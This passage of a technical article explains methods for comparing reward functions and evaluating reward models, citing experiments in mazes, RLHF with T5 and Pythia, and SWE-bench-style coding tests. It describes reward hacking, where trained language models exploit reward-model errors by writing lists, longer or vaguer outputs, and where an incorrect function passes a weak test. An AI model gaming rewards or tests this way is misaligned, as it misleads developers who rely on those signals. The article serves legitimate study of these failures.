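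With equal weight on all four steps, the true and entry rewards have a correlation of 0.45 after canonicalization and a distance of 0.53. Without canonicalization, the true reward would be 0.38 away from its shaped version and 0.46 away from the entry reward, so the harmless difference due to shaping would look almost as large as the real difference from the entry reward.

The rollout method may not detect the difference between the true and entry rewards. If the door locks behind the agent, an agent trained on either reward enters the room and stays there. If the door stays open, the agent trained on the entry reward keeps leaving so that it can enter again. Starting in the hall, it earns a true return of 1.33 out of a possible 2.

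For Path and Cliff, the EPIC distance is 0.27. EPIC gives this value without anyone having to simulate a slippery floor.

### What a small distance guarantees

The main theorem bounds the regret from optimizing the wrong reward. Let $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ be optimal policies for the two rewards, and let $G_{R_A}$ be the return under $R_A$. Then

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*)-G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*)\le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

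where $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the size of the reward's values. $K$ expresses the coverage condition. At every time step, neither policy may make any transition with more than $K$ times its probability under $\mathcal{D}$. If a policy makes a transition that $\mathcal{D}$ never includes, no finite $K$ exists and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The bound applies in untested environments where this condition holds, but it is loose. In the hall-and-room example, each step has a probability of 1/4 under $\mathcal{D}$ and a policy can repeat one step forever, so $K=4$. The bound is then at least 47, although no policy can lose more than 2. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require a distance of about 0.001 or less.

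If $\mathcal{D}$ is uniform over all transitions, including impossible ones, it satisfies the condition with $K$ no larger than the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a grid with 100 cells and four actions, this bound is 40,000. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend covering all plausible transitions and leaving out the impossible ones.

EPIC also takes little compute. In a task where an agent moves along a line, a quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies for the same purpose would have taken about four hours.

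### Learned rewards in a maze with a movable wall

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts how well policies perform. In PointMaze, a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. A second version of the maze has the wall in a different position, so a policy learned in the first maze runs straight into it.

The team trained four reward networks in the first maze, all on data generated from the true reward. One learned from numerical reward labels (regression) and another from comparisons between short stretches of movement (preferences). The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy to imitate an expert while training a reward network to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's. One AIRL reward depended only on states, and the other on states and actions.

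The team then trained policies from scratch on each reward, separately in each maze, and scored them with the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Policy trained jointly with the reward, first maze | New policies, first maze | New policies, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.03 | | −5.47 | −6.30 |
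| Preferences | 0.06 | | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained jointly with the AIRL rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, so someone who watched only the joint policies would have accepted both AIRL rewards. But new policies trained on the same rewards failed in both mazes, including the one where the rewards were learned. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable for the movements the joint policy makes, but not for those of a policy starting from scratch.

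Applied properly, the rollout method would have detected this, because it includes retraining. The experiment is stronger evidence against judging a reward by the policy learned alongside it than against the rollout method. It is also not a fair test of AIRL in general, although the team favoured AIRL by keeping the best of five runs.

The distances separate the good rewards from the bad ones in the unseen maze too, but they are less informative about smaller differences. The preference reward is further from the true reward than the regression reward is, yet policies trained on the preference reward did best in the unseen maze. They did even better than policies trained on the true reward, and the 95% intervals don't overlap (−5.22 to −4.88 for the preference reward, −7.14 to −5.82 for the true reward). One likely reason is that some rewards are easier to learn from than others. Training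 effects like this make rollout scores hard to interpret.

### A reward built to fool the comparison

The distances in the table use a coverage distribution that mixes random movement with an expert policy. Other distributions changed the distances for the four learned rewards by less than a factor of two and left their order unchanged. To find a case where the choice mattered more, the team designed a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the real goal.

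| Coverage distribution | EPIC distance of Mirage from the true reward |
|---|---|
| Expert policy | 0.00005 |
| Random movement | 0.017 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 |

The expert goes straight to the goal and random movement rarely gets around the wall, so neither set of samples covers much of the area where the rewards differ. On the random-movement samples, Mirage looks closer to the true reward (0.017) than the regression reward does (0.036). Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the first maze and −29.1 in the second.

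As with the hundred levels in the first section, more samples of the same kind don't help if they all leave out what distinguishes the candidates. The mixture worked because the expert gets past the wall and the random movements then stray from its route, but it could still miss a mirage in a more remote corner. With samples confined to a tiny square away from the goal, Mirage was 0.00003 from the true reward, while the regression reward, which trains nearly perfect policies, was 0.705 away.

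Gleave and colleagues observe that every method that treats a reward as a black box has this limit, including the rollout method. But the rollout method has an advantage over a fixed set of samples because it trains a policy to search for high rewards. The policy therefore tends to find a spot where the reward is too high, which is how the team's policies came to score −30. Running both checks is safer than relying on either alone, at least where training a policy is feasible.

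### Leaving out impossible transitions

Computing the canonical reward involves pairing states at random, so it uses rewards for transitions that can't happen, such as a household robot jumping from one end of a room to the other. This is deliberate, since a transition that is impossible in training may be possible in deployment. But a learned reward is a network trained on real transitions, so its output for an impossible one is more or less arbitrary.

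Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, show that this can ruin the comparison. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose the states in the averages:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\bar R_T(s')-\bar R_T(s)-\gamma\bar R_T(s,s').$$

Here $\bar R_T(s)$ is the average reward over steps the agent could take from $s$. The last term, $\bar R_T(s,s')$, is the average reward for going from a state reachable in one step from $s$ to a state reachable in one step from $s'$. This term can still pair states that no single step connects, but they are close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

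They tested both distances in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target. Higher returns are better, and the distances use samples from random movement:

| Task and reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of policies trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
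| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC puts both learned rewards about as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be, although policies trained on them do well. In Reacher, it puts the much worse reward slightly closer to the true reward than the better one. DARD orders the rewards correctly in both tasks. To confirm the cause of EPIC's errors, Wulfe and colleagues trained another regression reward on randomly paired states, like those EPIC averages over. In Bouncing Balls, that reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.014.

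DARD lacks EPIC's protection against changes in the environment because it needs a model of the transitions, which can be learned, and assumes that they will be much the same in deployment. It also works poorly where neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, as in PointMaze, because the noise in a learned reward then swamps the differences. Wulfe and colleagues found that a regression reward for PointMaze was 0.195 from the true reward by DARD but 0.015 by EPIC. When they made each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring rewards differed more, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. They could not exactly reproduce the returns that Gleave and colleagues had reported for PointMaze, so comparisons between the two papers' results need some caution.

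### Distances with bounds in both directions

The theorem for EPIC limits the regret when the distance is small, but a large distance doesn't imply that the regret will be large. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) look for distances that are small exactly when the possible regret is small. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is their name for a family of such distances.

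STARC starts from a theorem about when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. Scaling and shaping preserve this order, and so does moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action if the average stays the same, as in the first section's example, where 1,000 and −998 replace 1 and 1. EPIC and DARD remove only differences due to scaling and shaping, while STARC also removes differences due to moving reward between outcomes.

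A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a canonical version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping or by moving reward between outcomes.
2. Divide it by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

One way to carry out the first step is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right],$$

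where $S'$ is drawn from the actual outcomes of action $a$ in state $s$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that some fixed policy, such as a random one, can expect from $s$ onwards.

Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected returns under rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. Suppose that training on $R_2$ changes a policy $\pi_1$ into some policy $\pi_2$ with at least as high a return under $R_2$. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss under $R_1$ is then limited:

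$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ a constant. This covers any two policies, so it also applies when training stops early. EPIC's original bound covers only optimal policies. The loss is also relative to the range of returns that policies can earn. EPIC's bound uses the size of the reward's values, which shaping can make as large as one likes without affecting any policy's relative standing.

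The second theorem gives a lower bound: for any two rewards, there is some pair of policies for which the loss is at least a fixed multiple of the same expression. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which uses a STARC distance to study errors in inferred rewards, explains that without a lower bound, two rewards could be far apart even though exchanging them does little harm, in which case a better distance should exist. Any two distances that have both bounds agree up to constant factors.

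Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance between rewards can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same, so no reward can cause regret. The two results don't conflict, because a STARC distance is defined for a single environment, and in this one it is zero for every pair of rewards.

In the hall and room example, when the door locks behind the agent, the true reward gives 1 for entering the room and 1 for every step afterwards, a total of 2 from the moment of entry. The entry reward gives 1 only on entry. If the agent starts in the hall, every policy's total under the entry reward is half its total under the true reward, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

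| Distance between true and entry rewards | Door locks behind the agent | Door stays open |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| DARD | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| STARC | 0 | 0.53 |

(In the locked version, the coverage distribution contains only the three possible steps. The STARC figures use half the Euclidean distance between the normalized rewards.)

A distance of zero is correct while the room is locked, but misleading if someone plans to unlock the door. EPIC gives a nonzero distance in the locked room because it uses the reward for walking out, even though nobody can. That distance would be of little use if the reward were an arbitrary output of a network. Skalse and colleagues don't see the dependence on the environment as a serious limitation, since an evaluator can use the transitions of whatever environment matters. That works if the evaluator knows the deployment environment or can sample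 from it. Otherwise, a sensible approach would be to compute the distance in many levels and use the largest value, much as an adversary looks for the maze with the largest regret.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments of 32 states. With the same way of measuring size and distance, the correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Changing how size and distance were measured raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. One choice of these measures lowered the correlation to 0.052 when used with EPIC's canonical reward, so the choice of measures can matter more than the choice of method.

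Estimates in larger environments are less accurate. In Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the correct value is 0. This is probably because the estimate adds up absolute values, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order, with 1.26 for a reward that had a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. An evaluator can use estimates like these to rank rewards, but can't put them into the theorem to get a meaningful limit on regret.

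### Comparing rewards from few transitions

All of these calculations become harder when the evaluator has only a small sample of transitions and cannot look up the rewards for others. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, consider a ten-by-ten grid. It has at least 10,000 possible transitions between states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

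EPIC's usual estimate adds up the available rewards and divides by the number expected in a complete sample. If a state should have 100 outgoing transitions and the sample contains only four, each with a reward of 1, the estimated average is 0.04 instead of 1. This error keeps the shaping from canceling. In a simulation with eight states and a complete sample, the canonical value of one transition stayed the same however the reward was shaped, as it should. Its standard deviation rose to 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

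Their distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds four more averages to the canonical reward. These cancel the shaping that the other averages leave behind, and they mostly rely on transitions that the sample is likely to contain. The team proves that the largest possible leftover shaping, relative to the size of the rewards, is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes that the sample contains nearly all transitions that follow the environment's dynamics. It also compares only the worst cases, so it doesn't show that SRRD is more accurate on every sample.

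In experiments on 20 by 20 grids, the team sampled transitions from a reward and from a shaped version of it. When the samples were small, SRRD came closer than EPIC or DARD to the correct distance of zero. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the samples always covered less than 10% of all pairs, and EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation with no canonical step.

This test can only reveal false alarms, so a distance that was always zero would get a perfect score. A further experiment also requires telling different rewards apart. The team computed rewards for agents with different behaviour in seven domains, from grids to the game StarCraft II and hospital records, and used each distance to identify which agent a reward came from. For StarCraft II with the game's own score as the reward, SRRD identified the agent in 76.5% of cases, DARD in 69.5% and EPIC in 67.4%.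 Across 28 combinations of domain and reward, SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 and better than DARD in 24. The experiment doesn't measure how well the distances predict what a policy trained on a reward would do.

SRRD takes more computation than EPIC. With $N_V$ transitions to compare and $N_M$ samples for the averages, the number of reward evaluations grows as $N_V N_M^2$ for SRRD and DARD, and as the larger of $N_V N_M$ and $N_M^2$ for EPIC. With 1,000 of each, SRRD needs a billion reward evaluations and EPIC needs a million. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their comparison because its value estimates require an iterative calculation, which comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid.

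### Where the reference comes from

Each of these distances is measured between two rewards, so an evaluator needs a reward that is known to be right to check a learned one. If such a reward existed outside a benchmark, there would be little reason to learn another.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The first is to collect a large set of human judgements once, carefully train a stand-in for the true reward, and compare later rewards with that. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.03 of the stand-in, the new reward is within 0.08 of the true one. But nobody can measure the stand-in's distance from the true reward without having the true reward. This distance is just as hard to establish for the reward models that developers train on human preferences to score language model outputs.

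The second way is to learn rewards by several methods or from several datasets and see which rewards cluster together. Gleave and colleagues expect larger clusters to be more likely correct, since different methods produced similar results. That is reasonable when the methods make independent mistakes. But if all the demonstrations come from a maze where the cheese is in the corner, every method may learn to reward reaching the corner rather than the cheese, and the largest cluster would then be wrong.

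## Reward models with equal accuracy that train different language models

Developers of language models also lack a true reward, so they ask people which of two answers is better and train a network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read.

### From preferences to a reward

Each training example contains a prompt $x$, a response that a person preferred and a response that the person rejected. The reward model gives every response a score $r(x,y)$. Under the standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

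$$P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score difference of 0 means a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Adding a constant, such as 10, to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the data don't determine the constant.

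Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ responses and a program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is the policy, its response is the action, and the score is the reward. Training, often with PPO, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

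where $\pi_0$ is the language model before this stage and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. With a small $\lambda$, the policy can reach higher scores by writing responses that $\pi_0$ would rarely write.

### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, and it is measured only on responses like those in the dataset.

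Suppose two reward models are identical except that one adds a bonus for answers written as lists. If 8% of the responses in the dataset are lists, scattered at random, about 85% of the pairs contain no list, and both models rank those pairs identically. In nearly all the other pairs, one response is a list, and the bonus changes the ranking only if the two scores were close, so the models' accuracies will be almost equal. But RLHF with the second model trains the language model to write lists all the time, and the bonus then affects almost every score.

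In the maze and robot examples, the conditions changed because someone moved the policy to a new environment. Here, the optimization itself produces the unfamiliar responses, so the problem can appear even if users' prompts never change.

### Twenty-five reward models that differ only in their seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much such models differ. The experiment is old and its models are small, but few later studies control the causes of disagreement as well. The team pretrained T5, a family of language models, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

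| Parameters | Accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts | Accuracy on assistant dialogue | Accuracy on factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the 25 models. They are so small that accuracy gives hardly any reason to prefer one model to another.

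The team then had each reward model select the best of $n$ responses and asked how the other reward models scored its selection. These are the average scores for the largest models:

| Scored by | One random summary | Best of 64 summaries | One random dialogue reply | Best of 32 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model that selected it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 0.59 | 2.29 |
| Models with the same pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.59 | 2.10 |
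| Models with other pretraining seeds | 0.67 | 2.35 | 0.59 | 1.96 |

The summaries improved by 2.21 points when scored by the selecting model, but by 1.68 points, about a quarter less, when scored by models with other pretraining seeds. The selecting model's scores inevitably exaggerate the improvement somewhat, because the highest of 64 noisy scores is usually high partly through luck. Comparing the last two rows is more informative because none of those models did the selecting. Models with the same pretraining seed as the selecting model still scored the selected summaries higher than models with other seeds did, so they probably share some of its errors.

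Two of these models with different pretraining seeds chose the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining seed. Random choices would match less than 2% of the time. Larger models didn't agree more often. The smaller models, with 220 million parameters, agreed 30% of the time with different pretraining seeds and 59% with the same one.

Pairs of reward models disagreed more as RLHF went on, especially when $\lambda$ was low and their pretraining seeds differed. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by sampling summaries from the language model every 2,000 training steps and comparing how each pair ranked them.

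### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and combine their scores. Such a group is called an ensemble. Here are three invented reward models scoring three responses, of which only A is good:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers the question | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
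| B: off topic | 3.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| C: a long list that misses the point | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

When only A and B are available, Model 1 ranks B higher, and its error is large enough that the mean does too. If Model 1 had given B a score of 2.4, B's mean would have been about 0.8 and A would have won. The minimum and the penalty for disagreement select A with either score. When C is also available, all three rules select it because all three models overrate it.

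Taking the minimum of the models' scores makes sense only if the scores are on a common scale, but under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the predicted preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty in training that pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Their ensembles had five members, which shared a pretraining seed or each had a different one. A larger T5 reward model served as the judge. The table shows how often it preferred the selected response to one from the original language model, using the mean of the largest reward models:

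| Reward used for selection | Best of 64 summaries | Best of 32 dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble, same pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The mean usually did as well, or nearly as well, as any other rule, and the minimum generally did worse than the others. Extreme errors like Model 1's were probably not the main problem.

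In RLHF, ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward model. With the smallest reward models, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.03 to 0.01 on the Reddit task cut the judge's score from −0.46 to −1.78 when a single model gave the reward, and from −0.34 to −0.82 when an ensemble of models with different pretraining seeds did. At 770 million parameters, the same change lowered the score slightly with a single model, from 1.51 to 1.43, and raised it with the ensemble, from 1.85 to 2.04.

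The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may share their errors. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on this data. PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles, but detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge.

### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues found several behaviors that ensembles of reward models didn't prevent. In the dialogue data, roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After RLHF, the share was about 50% for three of the five individual reward models and for the ensemble. On the Reddit task, summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong, but is less useful.

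Disagreement between ensemble members is a reasonable measure of uncertainty for responses that are hard to rank but similar to the training data. For responses far from that data, all members may err in the same direction, and RLHF moves the policy toward those responses because they score highly.

A formula shows how little extra members help when errors are correlated. If each of $J$ reward models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between errors is $\rho$, the variance of the mean error is

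$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, averaging five models reduces the variance of the mean error to $0.6\sigma^2$, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to $0.505\sigma^2$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this variance, $v$, to limit how much the highest score among $K$ candidates can overstate that candidate's quality. If the errors have sufficiently thin tails, the overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises this limit by 41%.

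They also prove that an ensemble's scores can't reveal an error that all its members share. If every member scores a response 1 point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if the response were 1 point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a person's judgement or, for a program, the result of running it.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking, but treats them as independent draws from one distribution, such as separate training runs. Independent runs on the same biased data can still share a bias, and averaging more models doesn't remove it.

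Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee enough variety either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families to produce the reward. This reward rose more smoothly during training than one based on a single model's judgement. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising.

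### Giving uncertain scores less influence

Other recent work uses the disagreement between reward models to change how the language model trains. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) illustrates the idea with a simple simulation in which a policy chooses among three options with noisy reward estimates, and the worst option has the noisiest estimate. The policy ended up worse than choosing at random 39% of the time when it ignored the noise, and 0.15% of the time when it took the noise into account.

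The same three researchers develop a method called RAPO (Risk-Aware Policy Optimization) in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (first posted in 2024, since revised). They trained ten reward models identically and found that scores for the same response typically had a standard deviation of about 2, or a variance of about 4, on a scale from 1 to 20. Much of this spread came from some models scoring everything higher than others. The difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses varied less, with an average variance of 2.37 for chat and 0.09 for reasoning.

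RAPO replaces the average score $R$ with

$$S(x,y)=\frac{R(x,y)-c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)},$$

where $\sigma^2(x,y)$ is the variance across the ensemble and $c_x$ is an average score for the prompt that gives reliable scores more weight. Dividing by the variance pulls the score of a disputed response towards zero, so training has little effect on how often the language model writes it.

The researchers compared RAPO with ordinary PPO and with PPO using a reward that subtracts a tenth of the variance. The table gives the probability that the trained policy was worse than the original one, as judged by a separate reward model treated as the ground truth. "Small" and "large" refer to how far training could move the policy.

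| Method | Pythia-1.4B, small | Pythia-1.4B, large | Qwen2.5-7B, small | Qwen2.5-7B, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 15.5% | 37.8% | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| PPO with variance penalty | 15.7% | 37.2% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| RAPO | 14.8% | 24.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% |

RAPO's advantage on Qwen2.5-7B is large, but a method with a low risk of making a model worse won't necessarily improve it much. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that ordinary training may obtain more reward when the reward estimates are accurate.

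Their theory also assumes that the errors in the reward average to zero, which rules out a shared bias. RAPO's formula scores the three invented responses above at about +10 for the misleading list C, −10 for the good answer A and −0.1 for the off-topic B. The three models' scores vary least for C, so dividing by the variance magnifies their shared error.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

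A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be a poor training signal. Suppose a language model writes a good and a bad response to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both have perfect accuracy, but in policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the size of an update is proportional to the difference between the scores, so the second reward model produces updates 100 times smaller.

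Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* through reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses that the language model is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of $-1/3$. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. Multiplying all scores by 100 would remove the problem in the small example, so the team put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. Variance can still be low on a common scale if the scores differ mainly among responses that the language model hardly ever writes.

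In their main experiment, the team used an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's outputs and outputs from a standard dataset. They built another by shrinking the differences between the true scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's outputs | Accuracy on dataset outputs |
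|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on dataset outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The language model, Pythia-2.8B, improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on dataset outputs. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including one designed to make training slow, so the negative correlation shouldn't be read as a general rule.

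For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. This may be related to the PointMaze result in the previous section, where the preference reward also trained better policies than the true reward. The advantage doesn't last, because with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall.

The best reward model depends on the language model, because the variance depends on which responses the language model is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and no reward model was best for every language model. For best-of-$n$ selection, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the method uses only the order of the scores.

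### Whether benchmarks predict the trained model

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the most widely used benchmark, with 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-$n$ selection, but are only a helpful signal for PPO. Even with a high-scoring reward model, the trained policy could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different lineages of language models.

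A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark better predicts the performance of the language model it trains when the benchmark resembles the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' performance, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark matched to the task, explained over 60%.

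A reward model can have a high total score and still have a weakness that the policy can exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model with a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily train a better policy. Responses tended to get longer during training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some errors do no harm in training and a few help. It proposes alternative metrics that weight errors by the harm they do. These usually predict the trained model's performance better than accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

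In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two equally accurate reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. They used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter language model.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
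| Correct choices with an unsound reason (HelpSteer3) | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Language model trained with it | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the collapse. An unsound reason for preferring a comforting reply might be that it uses bullet points, when its real advantage is empathy. The same kind of shortcut filled Eisenstein's dialogue replies with lists.

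Lai and colleagues therefore propose counting a reward model's choice as correct only if its reason for the choice is also sound. Across their reward models, this stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained language model's performance, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. They also trained reward models to give sound reasons. Language models trained with these reward models averaged 59.7 and 61.7 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 for language models trained with reward models that were trained only to make the right choice.

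The correlations are based on a small number of reward models, some of which the team had trained to do well on the stricter score. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference reasons and also judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, so any consistent mistakes it makes would affect both the references and the judgments. A reward model's written reason may also differ from what determined its choice.

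## Coding agents whose solutions pass the same tests

Developers can often train a model on programming tasks without a learned reward model, because they can run the answer and see whether it works. A coding agent is a language model that acts by searching, reading and editing files and running commands. Each episode starts with an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature) and a repository (the project's code). It ends when the agent submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The environment then runs a test suite and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

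SWE-bench, the most popular benchmark of this kind, turns 2,294 resolved issues from 12 Python projects into such environments. The tests come from the pull request that fixed the issue. At least one test fails before the fix and passes afterwards, and others check that existing features still work. The agent doesn't see these tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers checked for vague issues and unfair tests.

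### Two programs and one missing value

Suppose a program fits a curve to pairs of numbers, and a user wants it to skip missing values. Here are two functions that prepare the pairs:

```python
def pairs_a(x, y):
    return [(a, b) for a, b in zip(x, y)
            if a is not None and b is not None]

def pairs_b(x, y):
    x = [a for a in x if a is not None]
    y = [b for b in y if b is not None]
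    return list(zip(x, y))
```

The only test uses `x = [1, None, 3]` and `y = [2, None, 6]`. Both functions return (1, 2) and (3, 6), so both earn a reward of 1. If `y` is `[2, 4, 6]` instead, the first function returns the same pairs, but the second incorrectly returns (1, 2) and (3, 4). This input reveals the difference between the two functions, like a distinguishing level in the mazes.

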